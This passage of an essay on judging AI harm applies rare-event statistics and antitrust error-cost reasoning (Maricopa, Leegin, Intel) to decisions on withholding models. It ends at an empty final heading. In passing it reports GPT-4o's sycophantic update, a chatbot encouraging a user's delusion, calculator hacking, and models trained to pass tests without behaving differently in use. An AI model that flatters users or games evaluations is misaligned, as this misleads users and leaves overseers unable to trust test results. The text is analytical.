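Usage data come from people who chose how to use a model. With these data, researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, or one kind of conversation with another, on a scale that no trial can match. But the people being compared may differ in more than how they use a chatbot.

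OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the version of the chatbot that people were assigned made no significant difference, but those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned the versions at random but not the amount of use, so the trial could not show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people talk to chatbots more.

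*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has a similar gap. It examines real conversations for signs that the AI might disempower the user, and finds that users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, which is further evidence that approval is a poor measure of benefit. However, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer to the same question.

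Incident reports usually involve no comparison. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Dividing 50 cases by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives one in 16 million, is not a sensible way to estimate the risk, because most crises never reach a newspaper and some of these people might have had one without a chatbot.

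OpenAI produced a figure with a proper denominator. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, more than 11,000 times as many as the newspaper found. But this estimate has no comparison group either. Some people who never use a chatbot also develop psychosis or mania, so the estimate does not show how many of these users ChatGPT harmed, if any. The estimate also covers users of a newer model that flattered less.

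A lack of reports can be just as hard to interpret. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They did not yet search conversations for signs of distress, so they were unlikely to find much of it.

Incident reports are most useful for showing that a harm can happen and how it happens. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a delusion over several weeks gives researchers a theory of harm that they can test in other ways. The transcript could also support a finding of potential effects.

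### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that evaluators run a model many times and nothing goes wrong. If the true chance of harm on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is:

P(no harm) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

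A model that causes no harmful events in a thousand test runs could still cause them at a rate of 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that would be 30,000 harmful events a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. To rule out a rate above ten events a day, evaluators would need three million runs with no harmful events.

In practice the bound is often higher than 3/n, because reworded questions are not independent runs and test questions may not resemble the ones users ask. The formula also assumes that evaluators notice every harmful event. If they notice only one in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 3%, or 300,000 events a day.

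Rare harm is even harder to detect when people also suffer it without the model, because evaluators then have to compare two rates. Suppose that 0.07% of people would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway, and that a chatbot doubles that rate. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect the increase. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 in each, so at a rate of 0.07% the expected number of cases per group was 0.24. Their trial was large enough to detect a small change in average satisfaction, but it would almost certainly have missed a doubling in signs of psychosis or mania.

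Companies have enough users to do better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. A staged release to just 34,000 of them could have detected such an effect, but only if OpenAI had been recording signs of distress.

### Harm that is late, widespread or irreversible

Some harm appears only after the test has ended. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether the effects they found after three weeks would grow or level off over months or years. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

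Other harm is spread so thinly that nobody reports it. Someone who becomes 0.19 points less satisfied with their social life does not file a complaint, just as the buyers of detergent from the German cartel probably never noticed paying a few cents more. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up to serious harm across hundreds of millions of users. They may well be right, but any error in the estimate is multiplied by the same number of users. Economists can add up overcharges in euros, but there is no obvious way to add up small losses of satisfaction and weigh them against better advice.

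The best reply to these difficulties is that evaluators can keep learning after release. If a developer starts by using the new model for 1% of ten million daily uses, a harm rate of 0.3% would cause about 300 harmful events on the first day instead of 30,000. If careful monitors found no harm in those 100,000 uses, the upper bound on the harm rate would fall to 0.003%. Monitoring can also continue for years, which helps detect late harm, and keeping some users on the old version lets the developer detect small average effects.

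The GPT-4o update supports this reply only in part. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could restore the old model, so most users had the update for less than a week. But the small test before the launch was also a staged release, and it missed the problem because OpenAI was watching the wrong outcome. The company has since planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users can comment on a model before launch. Their comments may reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, although people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably not typical of the people it might harm.

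Staged release works because a developer can withdraw a model before it does too much damage. It is of little use if the first harmful event is a catastrophe, such as a successful attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to make. To prevent such an attack, evaluators have to act on what the model can do or tends to do, before they have any outcomes to measure.

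## When a general ban costs less than case-by-case inquiry

Evaluators who act before they have outcomes to measure will sometimes withhold a harmless model. If they investigate each model instead, they will still make mistakes and will also spend time and money. Courts face the same choice when they decide whether to ban a whole class of agreements or examine them one by one.

Frank Easterbrook, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed a way to choose between a general ban and case-by-case inquiry in his 1984 article "The Limits of Antitrust". He argued that judges will make mistakes whatever rule they follow, because they have imperfect information about business practices. According to Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook*, he wanted the legal system to minimize the total of three costs: harmful practices that escape condemnation,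 beneficial practices that courts condemn or deter, and the cost of the system itself.

This reasoning sometimes favors a ban. A commentary on the article in Competition Policy International gives the example of price fixing, where condemning a few beneficial agreements is better than letting a larger number of harmful ones go unpunished.

### The formula

The comparison needs six quantities:

- h is the share of the class that is harmful.
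- s is the chance that an inquiry catches harmful conduct.
- q is the chance that an inquiry clears harmless conduct.
- F is the cost of a false condemnation.
- M is the cost of a false clearance.
- K is the cost of the inquiry.

An authority that bans the whole class makes only one kind of mistake, which is to condemn harmless conduct. That costs (1 − h)F per case on average. An authority that inquires into each case condemns less harmless conduct but misses some harmful conduct, so its average cost is:

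(1 − h)(1 − q)F + h(1 − s)M + K

A ban therefore costs less when:

(1 − h)qF < h(1 − s)M + K

A general ban costs less than case-by-case inquiry when the cost of condemning harmless conduct that an inquiry would have cleared is lower than the cost of harmful conduct that the inquiry would have missed plus the cost of the inquiry itself.

Take s = 0.7, q = 0.8, F = 10, M = 20 and K = 1. If 95% of the class is harmful, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 6.7, so the authority should ban the class. If only 30% is harmful, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 2.8, so it should inquire. The authority could also allow everything, which costs hM per case. The table gives the average cost of each approach.

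| Harmful share | Ban all | Inquire into each | Allow all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 6.8 | 19.0 |

With these numbers, allowing everything is best if less than about 19% of the class is harmful, and a ban is best if more than 50% is. Case-by-case inquiry is best only between those figures.

*On Optimal Legal Standards for Competition Policy When Firms Do Not Know* (Katsoulacos and Ulph, 2008) derives the same condition for a ban but leaves out K. It also shows why an authority should not always act on the result of an inquiry. In its example, 90% of the conduct is harmless, and the inquiry catches 90% of harmful cases and clears 80% of harmless ones. Of every 100 cases, the inquiry would flag 27 as harmful, and 18 of those would be harmless. Condemning the flagged cases makes sense only if the damage from a harmful case is more than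 twice the benefit from a harmless one.

A similar problem arises when nearly all the conduct is harmful. In the 95% row of the table, the inquiry would clear about a third of the cases, and 88% of those would be harmful. An authority that knew this could ignore the clearances and condemn everyone. Seifert (2020), in *Optimal Legal Standards for Competition Policy Revisited*, shows that if a regulator makes the best statistical use of its evidence, mistakes never do more harm with inquiries than with a flat rule. Katsoulacos and Ulph (2020), in *Optimal legal standards for competition policy further re-visited*, reply that their own formula is still valid for choosing between the two.

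The disagreement matters less for courts than for AI evaluators. A judge who has heard convincing evidence that an agreement is harmless can hardly condemn it just because most similar agreements are harmful, but an evaluator may reasonably distrust one clean result from a model of a kind that usually causes trouble. If no result would change the evaluator's mind, though, the inquiry wastes K.

### How the rule changes what firms do

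The costs counted so far come only from cases that reach the authority. Many cases never do, and firms decide how to behave partly by guessing what would happen if theirs did. Katsoulacos and Ulph's more general analysis, *On optimal legal standards for competition policy* (2009), therefore adds each rule's effect on firms that are still deciding whether to act. It also allows for delay and for the fact that authorities investigate only some of the conduct.

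Their 2008 paper analyzes this for firms that do not know whether their own conduct is harmful. Suppose a firm has a one-in-five chance of being investigated and would pay a penalty of 100 if condemned, but would keep any profit it had already made. Under a ban, its expected penalty is 20, so it acts only if it expects to gain more than 20. Under the inquiry in the example, with a class of conduct that is 95% harmful, the authority condemns 67.5% of the firms it investigates, so the expected penalty falls to 13.5. Firms that expect to gain between 13.5 and 20 now go ahead, and 95% of them do harm.

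When most of a class is harmless, the flat rule to compare with inquiry is allowing everything. Compared with that rule, inquiry deters too much. If 10% of the class is harmful, the expected penalty is 5, which deters every firm that would gain less than 5, even though nine in ten of those firms would have done no harm. Katsoulacos and Ulph conclude that an inquiry only just accurate enough to reduce the losses from mistakes does worse overall than a flat rule. It has to be much more accurate to make up for its effect on deterrence.

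This conclusion depends heavily on firms not knowing whether their conduct is harmful. *Legal Uncertainty, Competition Law Enforcement Procedures and Optimal Penalties* (Katsoulacos and Ulph, 2014) also considers firms that know this but don't know what the authority will decide. In the example, a harmful firm would then expect a penalty of 14, while a harmless firm would expect only 4. If the authority raised the penalty from 100 to about 143, these figures would rise to 20 and 5.7. The higher penalty would deter harmful conduct as strongly as a ban does, while deterring far fewer harmless firms.

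The 2014 paper finds that a flat rule is never better than inquiry when penalties are set at the best level. But it leaves out the cost of inquiry and assumes that inquiry leads to less costly mistakes than a flat rule. An authority still needs the formula to test that assumption.

### *Maricopa* and the choice of a class

The hardest number to obtain is usually h. Courts estimate it from experience, and *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) is a leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on how they may use that experience. Arizona doctors had agreed on maximum fees they would claim for patients covered by certain insurance plans. They argued that the cap made it easier for customers to pay, and that courts had too little experience with health care competition cases to condemn it without an inquiry.

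The Court held, by four votes to three, that the agreement was illegal per se. It reasoned that, in general, courts may condemn a type of restraint outright once experience lets them predict with confidence that it would fail the rule of reason. It accepted that some agreements would be banned that might have proved reasonable on a full inquiry, because the per se rule made the law more certain and lawsuits cheaper. In effect, the Court was comparing F with K. It also refused to make an exception for courts' lack of experience with health care, since they had plenty of experience with price fixing.

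The doctors and the Court were really disagreeing about which class to put the agreement in. It was price fixing between competitors, a class in which h is close to 1, but it also belonged to the much smaller class of agreements by doctors to cap their fees, for which nobody knew h. If h in the smaller class was 0.4, an inquiry would be the better choice on the example's numbers.

A larger class provides more cases from which to estimate h, but those cases may be less like the one in question. In *Maricopa*, the US Supreme Court chose the larger class. In *Budapest Bank*, the Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious about an agreement that looked like price fixing but worked differently. The European approach seems better when there is a specific reason to think the unusual feature changes the effect. A cap on fees might be such a feature, because a cartel normally wants high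 prices. The US Court answered that a cap can also discourage new competitors and deter experiments. That is plausible, but it does not show how often caps do so.

### From *Dr. Miles* to *Leegin*

The history of minimum resale prices shows what can happen when a court bans a class of agreements with little experience of them. In *Dr. Miles* (1911), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce the minimum prices that a medicine maker had set for dealers, and such agreements were illegal per se for 96 years. When the Court abandoned the rule in *Leegin*, the majority criticized the 1911 decision for relying on old legal doctrine, including a treatise from 1628, rather than economic effects.

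*Leegin* began when a maker of leather goods stopped supplying Kay's Kloset, a shop near Dallas that discounted its products. The trial judge applied the ban and excluded expert testimony about the policy. The shop won $1.2 million, which the law automatically tripled. Excluding the testimony spared the court an inquiry, but it also kept the jury from hearing the best evidence that the policy was harmless.

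The US Supreme Court majority relied mainly on economic theory to justify dropping the ban. A shop that trains its staff and displays a product well may lose the sale to a discounter that does neither. A minimum price removes the discounter's advantage, so more shops may offer good service, and the brand may compete better with other brands. The majority accepted that minimum prices can also help manufacturers or retailers run a cartel.

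The US Supreme Court majority admitted that research on how often resale price maintenance helps or harms competition was limited, but said that nothing in it suggested that beneficial uses were rare. It cited a review of enforcement actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 1965 and 1982, which found that most of the cases probably did not involve retailers colluding and forcing manufacturers to cooperate. It also noted that both the FTC and the Department of Justice recommended dropping the ban. The majority concluded that nobody could say "with any degree of confidence" that such agreements always tend to restrict competition, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Resale Price Maintenance No Longer a Per Se Antitrust Offense* (2008).

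The four dissenting justices had better evidence about prices. From 1937 to 1975, Congress had let states permit minimum resale prices, and only some did, so economists could compare prices in states with and without them. The dissent cited a Justice Department estimate that the agreements had raised prices by 19 to 27%. According to *Supreme Court Lifts Ban on Minimum Retail Pricing* (2007), economists estimated that such agreements had covered about 10% of consumer purchases, and Justice Breyer calculated that the higher prices would cost a family of four $750 to $1,000 a year in 2007 dollars.

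The majority replied that higher prices do not prove harm, because better service also costs money. That is true, but it also means that a court cannot use prices alone to tell good agreements from bad ones. Breyer doubted that courts could easily identify the beneficial agreements, which is a doubt about s and q in the formula. He also saw no change in conditions that justified overruling such an old decision. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the dissenters also thought businesses had come to rely on it.

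In their 2008 paper, Katsoulacos and Ulph side with the dissent. They assume that 75% of minimum price agreements are harmful, that clearing a harmful agreement does twice as much damage as condemning a harmless one, and that an inquiry clears half of the harmless agreements. Under these assumptions, even a free inquiry has to catch about 92% of the harmful agreements to do better than a ban. They doubt that economists' methods are that accurate.

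The calculation is correct, but its inputs are assumed for the sake of argument. If half of the agreements are harmful, the inquiry has to catch only 75% of the harmful ones, and if 30% are harmful, 42% is enough. The paper quotes the economist Michael Salinger, who says there is "no practical way to take a random sample" of a business practice and count the harmful cases. Neither the majority nor the dissent could therefore measure the share of harmful agreements they were arguing about.

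The US rule also allows fewer bans than the formula does. A class that is 75% harmful falls short of the "always or almost always" standard, but the formula may still favor banning it. In *EU competition law devours its children*, Nagy argues for an even stricter view of the EU's object category. He says it involves no trade-off, because it should cover only types of agreement that courts can condemn without any substantial risk of error.

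Fairness is one reason to prefer these stricter standards. Fining a firm for harmless conduct is unjust, even if the rule works well on average. This reason is weaker when a developer withholds a model, since withholding it is not a punishment.

A ban also makes it harder to discover that the ban was a mistake. Much of the dissent's evidence about minimum prices existed only because Congress had relaxed the ban for 38 years. Otherwise, American courts would have had little recent evidence of what the agreements did when they were legal. An AI developer that never releases a certain kind of model will have the same problem, although it can still learn something from simulations or from similar models that other companies release.

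### Whether markets correct mistakes

Easterbrook thought it was worse for courts to condemn a useful practice than to allow a harmful one. If a court wrongly allows a firm to charge high prices, those prices attract competitors, who eventually bring them down. No similar process corrects a court that wrongly condemns a useful practice, because later courts follow its decision. He therefore wanted the rule of reason to err toward wrongly allowing practices, according to Competition Policy International's commentary. Priest (2010), in *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition*, traces this view to the work of Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, who had more faith in markets than in governments' attempts to correct monopolies and expected judges to make mistakes.

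History gives his view some support. *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* argues that economists and courts tend to attribute new business practices to monopoly at first, and that economists almost always find benefits later. *Dr. Miles*, if it was a mistake, lasted a long time. But a court can also set a bad precedent by wrongly allowing a practice, so false clearances may last a long time too.

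The usual objection is that markets often fail to correct a false clearance. A dominant firm can keep earning high profits if competitors can hardly enter its market, as in *Google Android*. Even when competitors do enter, customers do not get back what they overpaid in the meantime.

Gal and Padilla (2024), in *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms*, argue that when firms use sophisticated algorithms, existing legal presumptions often make false clearances more common and more harmful. Less often, they argue, the presumptions can also make false condemnations worse. If only a few firms have the data and software to predict what customers will buy, for example, new competitors may find it harder to enter the market.

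Defenders of error-cost reasoning can reply that the formula accounts for market correction through M, without assuming that it occurs. Suppose a harmful practice does 4 units of harm a year and competitors end it after five years, so that M is 20. If 30% of the class is harmful, the authority should inquire. If competitors take 15 years, M is 60, the right side of the formula rises from 2.8 to 6.4, and the authority should ban the class instead. Someone who doubts that markets correct themselves can therefore use the same formula with a larger M.

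This is a good defense of the formula, but not of Easterbrook's preference for false clearances, which still depends on M being fairly small. Lindeboom argues that people's views about the two kinds of error ultimately depend on which institutions they consider competent. Someone who trusts courts more than markets will probably choose higher values for s, q and M. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but using it requires both sides to say which numbers they disagree about.

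The market for AI models corrects some mistakes quickly, as when complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But a company has little commercial reason to remove a harmful behavior that its customers enjoy. The market protects people who are not customers even less, such as the victims of an attack that a model helped plan. Evaluators should not reduce M for those harms on the assumption that competition will correct them.

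### Withholding a model

An AI developer can use the formula to decide whether to withhold every model that fails a certain test, which is the equivalent of a ban, or to investigate each one further. F is then the benefit people lose when the developer withholds a harmless model, M is the damage from releasing a harmful one, and h is the share of failing models that would do harm in use.

In the earlier illustration of a model that fails a test, the chance of harm, h, was 0.27. With the other numbers unchanged, the left side of the formula is 5.8 and the right side is 2.6, so the developer should investigate. The same illustration gave an h of 0.9 for a cartel whose agreement the authority had already proved. That makes the left side 0.8 and the right side 6.4, so a ban is much better.

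Katsoulacos and Ulph point out that in fast-moving industries, case-by-case inquiry can lose most of its advantage when investigations are long. If a developer replaces its models every six months and an inquiry takes five, an inquiry that starts when a model is released can prevent only the last month of harm. Holding the model back until the inquiry ends would amount to a five-month ban, and K would have to include the benefits lost during those months.

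A withholding rule would also influence how developers train their models, and it is unclear which of Katsoulacos and Ulph's assumptions about knowledge best fits developers. Developers usually know more about their models than outsiders do, but they do not always know how a model will misbehave. OpenAI, for example, forecast calculator hacking poorly. Developers might also train a model to pass the test without changing how it behaves in use. The 2008 paper does not consider this response, because it assumes that the authority can tell for certain whether a firm has taken the action. If a strict rule led developers to respond this way, the test would become less informative and h would be harder to estimate.

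The result is very different if a false clearance could be catastrophic. Suppose M is 100,000, which is 10,000 times the cost of withholding a harmless model, and s, q, F and K stay the same. A ban then costs less than an inquiry whenever h is above about one in 4,300. If the evaluators' best guess is that h lies between 0.1% and 5%, they do not need a better estimate, because a ban costs less across the whole range. Even at 0.1%, the left side of the formula is about 8 and the right side is 31.

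The evaluators could also improve the inquiry. If h is 0.1%, an inquiry that catches more than 93% of harmful models costs less than a ban. If h is 5%, it has to catch nearly 99.9%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the evaluators would have to test the inquiry on about 2,300 models known to be harmful and catch every one. Nobody has that many catastrophic models to test, so for harms this severe the evaluators will probably have to rely on a ban, or on safeguards that make M smaller.

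Someone could use this argument to justify withholding almost any model by imagining a large enough disaster. One way to limit this is to include in M only the harm that withholding the model would prevent, which may be very little if a competitor is about to release a similar model with fewer safeguards. F may also be larger than it first appears, for instance if the model would have helped researchers develop a vaccine.

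The other limit is that h is hard to estimate. The range of 0.1% to 5% starts at one in 1,000, which evaluators cannot readily distinguish from one in 10,000, and at one in 10,000 an inquiry would be the better choice if the other numbers stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore have some positive evidence of danger before they withhold a model on these grounds. A test showing that the model can guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon would count, but the fact that nobody has ruled out a disaster would not.

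## Who must prove what, and how much

If evaluators need evidence of danger before they can withhold a model, they bear the burden of proof. A different rule could make the developer prove that the model is safe. Evidence about a new model is usually scarce, so the choice between these rules can decide whether the model is withheld.

Competition law offers more than these two options because it uses presumptions. A presumption is a conclusion that a court draws from a proven fact unless the other side disproves that conclusion. The American per se rule is one extreme. As *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval* (2022) explains, courts "conclusively" presume that certain agreements are unreasonable, so a defendant cannot defend itself by showing that its agreement did no harm. At the other extreme, no presumption applies and the authority has to prove the effects itself. Many cases fall in between.

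### The sliding scale

The European Commission describes this middle ground in its 2026 guidelines on Article 102, the rule against abuse of a dominant position. Under paragraph 58, the more likely a type of conduct generally is to distort competition, the less evidence the Commission needs about the particular case.

Probability theory gives a reason for this. Evidence changes the odds that conduct is harmful as follows:

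Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if harmful ÷ chance of it if harmless)

Suppose an authority wants to be 90% sure that conduct is harmful, which means odds of 9 to 1. If 80% of conduct of that type is harmful, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the evidence has to be 2.25 times as likely to appear in a harmful case as in a harmless one. If 20% is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the evidence has to be 36 times as likely. The Commission does not attach numbers to its scale, and the starting odds are often hard to know, as the dispute over minimum resale prices showed.

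The guidelines place different types of conduct at different points on the scale. If a dominant search engine lists its own shopping service above those of its competitors, the Commission must show that this distorts competition in the particular case. For exclusive dealing, the Commission presumes that competition is distorted because it considers the risk high enough, though it accepts that the practice does not exclude competitors in every case. Exclusive dealing covers any obligation or reward that leads a customer to buy all or most of what it needs from the dominant firm, and 75% has counted as "most".

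The law treats a brewery that is not dominant more favorably for the same kind of contract. In the Frankfurt publican's case, the court had to find out how many other pubs had similar ties before it could condemn the agreement. A dominant brewery would have to produce the evidence in its own defense.

Under the guidelines, a firm can argue, for example, that its exclusive contracts covered too little of the market, for too short a time, to exclude anyone. It can also argue that competitors could still compete effectively for the customer's business, or that the customer would have bought everything from it anyway. The chipmaker Qualcomm won a case partly on this last ground. De Ridder's *Varieties of an Effects-Based Approach to Abuse of Dominance* reports that the General Court found no competitor could meet Apple's technical requirements, so Qualcomm's payments for exclusivity could not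 have stopped Apple from switching. The guidelines now limit this argument, in principle, to cases where customers knew when they signed that nobody else could supply them.

If a firm rebuts the presumption, the Commission can still prove its case through an ordinary inquiry into effects, examining all the relevant circumstances, including the firm's market power and the length of the contracts.

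The Commission is strictest about conduct that is "by its very nature harmful to competition". Examples include paying customers not to sell a particular competitor's product and dismantling infrastructure that a competitor relies on. Once the Commission establishes that a firm's conduct is of this kind, it treats it as distorting competition without further proof. The firm may argue that its conduct does not belong in this category. It may also try to justify the conduct, though the Commission thinks this is very unlikely to succeed.

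Suppose a dominant railway tears up a track that a competitor relies on, then proves that the competitor could have used another line at no extra cost. EU courts have not decided whether such proof would help the railway. Until they do, the Commission's position is that a firm could succeed only "very exceptionally" by showing that its conduct was incapable of excluding anyone. The Commission promises to change its practice if the courts apply the same requirements to such conduct as to object restrictions under Article 101. That might not help firms much, because the Commission notes that effects would then be irrelevant to the classification, and the railway would lose even its exceptional chance of relying on them. But the railway would have a stronger basis for demanding the careful study of context that courts require in object cases.

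### The quarrel over the 2024 draft

The Commission originally wanted to presume more. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) lists five practices that the Commission, in a 2024 draft, presumed would exclude competitors: exclusive purchase or supply contracts, rebates in return for exclusivity, predatory pricing, margin squeeze and some kinds of tying. Margin squeeze means charging competitors so much for something they need that they cannot match the dominant firm's retail price. Tying means selling one product only together with another.

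In *The European Commission's draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses*, Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025) supported well-designed presumptions but criticized the ones in the draft. They argued that economics did not justify a presumption against tying, since firms often innovate by combining products, and customers may save time by buying them together. They also complained that the draft did not say how much evidence would rebut a presumption. If no firm could meet the standard, the presumption would not be rebuttable in practice, and firms would in effect have to prove their innocence.

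De Ridder's defense of the draft depends on distinguishing the legal burden, which determines who loses if the judges are still unsure at the end of the case, from the evidentiary burden, which determines who has to produce evidence next. On de Ridder's reading of recent judgments, a presumption shifts only the evidentiary burden. A dominant firm therefore has to cast doubt on the Commission's case with supporting evidence, but does not have to prove that its conduct was harmless. De Ridder adds that a correct decision is little better than a false clearance if it comes after competition has suffered lasting damage.

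This is a good answer if courts apply the distinction strictly. The draft made that less certain by having the Commission give "due weight" to the conduct's usually high potential to exclude competitors. A firm might cast serious doubt on the case against it and still lose because of what other firms usually do.

The final guidelines apply an express presumption to exclusive dealing, including exclusivity rebates, and give examples of how to rebut it. They provide separate tests for predatory pricing, margin squeeze and tying. White & Case calls the remaining presumptions "soft". The Commission also added a mild presumption in firms' favor by stating that it will not usually consider a firm dominant if its market share is below 40%.

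Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, welcomes the narrowing but objects that a firm may have to defend an exclusive contract before the Commission has shown that it affects much of the market. The guidelines leave part of Akman and colleagues' question unanswered. They require "sufficient evidence" that conduct does not distort competition, which sounds more demanding than casting doubt, but they don't specify how much is sufficient.

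### Intel's rebates

The chipmaker Intel spent 15 years using evidence to contest a presumption. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2017), Intel had roughly 70% or more of the market for x86 processors, the kind used in Windows computers. Between 2002 and 2007 it gave rebates to Dell, Lenovo, HP and NEC if they bought all or almost all of their x86 processors from Intel. It also paid Media-Saturn, a European electronics retailer, to sell only computers with Intel's x86 processors. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to exclude its competitor AMD.

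The Commission relied on *Hoffmann-La Roche*, a 1979 judgment that treated exclusivity rebates by dominant firms as abusive. The Commission said it did not need to examine whether Intel's rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor, but it did so at length and concluded that they could.

Such a calculation depends heavily on the "contestable share", the part of a customer's purchases that it could realistically move to another supplier. The earlier example of a drinks producer shows why. The producer charged €10 a crate, took 10% off an order for 100 crates if the shop bought them all from it, and had costs of €6 a crate. If the shop can buy c crates elsewhere, the most a competitor can charge for each is:

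10 − 100/c

If c is 20, as before, the competitor loses money. If c is 30, it can charge €6.67 and make a profit. The result changes at 25 crates, so an authority that estimates a contestable share of 20% would condemn a rebate that it would clear at an estimate of 30%.

The General Court dismissed Intel's challenge in 2014. It saw no need to check the calculation, because it thought the rebates were unlawful regardless of the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) set that ruling aside. If a firm submits evidence during the investigation that its conduct could not have restricted competition, the Commission must analyze how dominant the firm was, how much of the market the rebates covered, and their terms, size and duration. It must also consider whether the firm had a strategy to exclude competitors at least as efficient as itself.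 The General Court should have considered Intel's criticisms of the calculation, because the calculation had played an important part in the Commission's decision.

Intel had argued, among other things, that its rebates covered only 14% of the market on average, compared with about 40% in two earlier cases. It also pointed out that Dell began buying from AMD when its rebates from Intel were at their highest.

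*The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) describes how the judges examined the Commission's calculation for each customer. Intel's evidence gave them doubts about Dell's contestable share. For HP, the Commission had not proved that the rebates could exclude competitors throughout the period. For NEC, it had used the wrong value for the rebates and applied one quarter's results to several years. It had misjudged the value of Lenovo's non-cash benefits and reused NEC's results for Media-Saturn without explaining why. The judges also found that it had not properly assessed how much of the market the rebates covered or how long they lasted. They annulled the finding on the rebates and the entire fine.

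*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) records that the Commission lost its appeal, which ended this part of the case. Intel won even though nobody had proved that the rebates were harmless, because the presumption of innocence applies in these cases and the Commission had to prove its case so that the judges had no doubt.

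A smaller part of the decision survived, which concerned Intel's restrictions on how HP, Acer and Lenovo used AMD's processors. The EU courts call these "naked restrictions", and they now serve as an example of conduct that is harmful by its nature. The Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for them in 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court upheld the finding of abuse but cut the fine to about €237 million, partly because the restrictions affected relatively few computers.

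Lawyers still disagree about what happened to the presumption. Chilling Competition's *Comments on Intel* (2017) concluded that the law had hardly changed, except that firms could now rebut the presumption. After the 2024 judgment, Assimakis Komninos, a partner at White & Case, told Euronews (2024) that the ruling strongly endorsed analysis of effects and contradicted the Commission's draft guidelines. The General Court had moved toward that view in 2022, saying that a "mere presumption" could never relieve the Commission of the duty to analyze effects. The final guidelines still cite the Intel case in support of the presumption. The two positions differ most when a firm submits no evidence, but Intel submitted a great deal.

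### Losing at the first step

Under the American rule of reason, a plaintiff starts without even a rebuttable presumption in its favor. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the US Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in its market. If it succeeds, the defendant must show that the restraint benefits competition in some way. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less harmful restraint could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

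American Express charged shops more than its competitors did and barred shops from encouraging customers to pay with a cheaper card. The federal government and several states sued, and the trial judge found that the ban had allowed the company to raise shops' fees. The Supreme Court ruled for American Express by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that card companies serve shops and cardholders in the same transaction, so the plaintiffs had to prove harm to both groups taken together. Higher fees for shops were not enough, since they could help pay for cardholders' rewards. The dissenters would have accepted the evidence about shops at the first step and then required American Express to prove any benefit that outweighed the harm.

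The dispute was therefore largely about who had to account for the cardholders. The *Cartes Bancaires* judges also insisted on considering both sides of a card system, but the Commission could still try to prove effects after it had failed to prove object, while the plaintiffs in *American Express* had nothing else to rely on.

In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the plaintiffs got through all three steps. The association, which runs most American college sports, limited what colleges could give their athletes. It did not dispute that its members had the power to hold down athletes' pay, and the trial judge found that they had used it. The association argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs. The judge accepted this as a reason to limit payments unrelated to education, but not education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships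 and paid internships, because allowing those benefits would do less harm to competition without making college sport less popular. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this result. It refused to approve the rules after only a quick look and warned lower courts not to treat the three steps as a "rote checklist".

Such victories are rare. Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, describes reviewing all 495 rule-of-reason cases from 1977 to 1999. Plaintiffs lost 84% of them because they could not prove a significant harm to competition, and courts weighed harms against benefits in only 4%. In the following decade, 97% of cases failed for lack of that proof. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court cited a longer count in which 809 of 897 cases since 1977, or 90%, had ended this way. Courts weighed harms against benefits in just 26 of the 897.

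These figures show that the first burden matters far more in practice than the later ones. They don't show that 90% of the restraints were harmless. Some plaintiffs had weak cases, but others may have lacked the data to prove a real harm, and defendants often settle strong claims before a judge decides them. Carrier also complains that courts are now removing the weighing of harms and benefits from the test. Courts seldom reached that stage, so the change will probably affect few cases, though it could matter a great deal in those few.

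### What AI developers have to show

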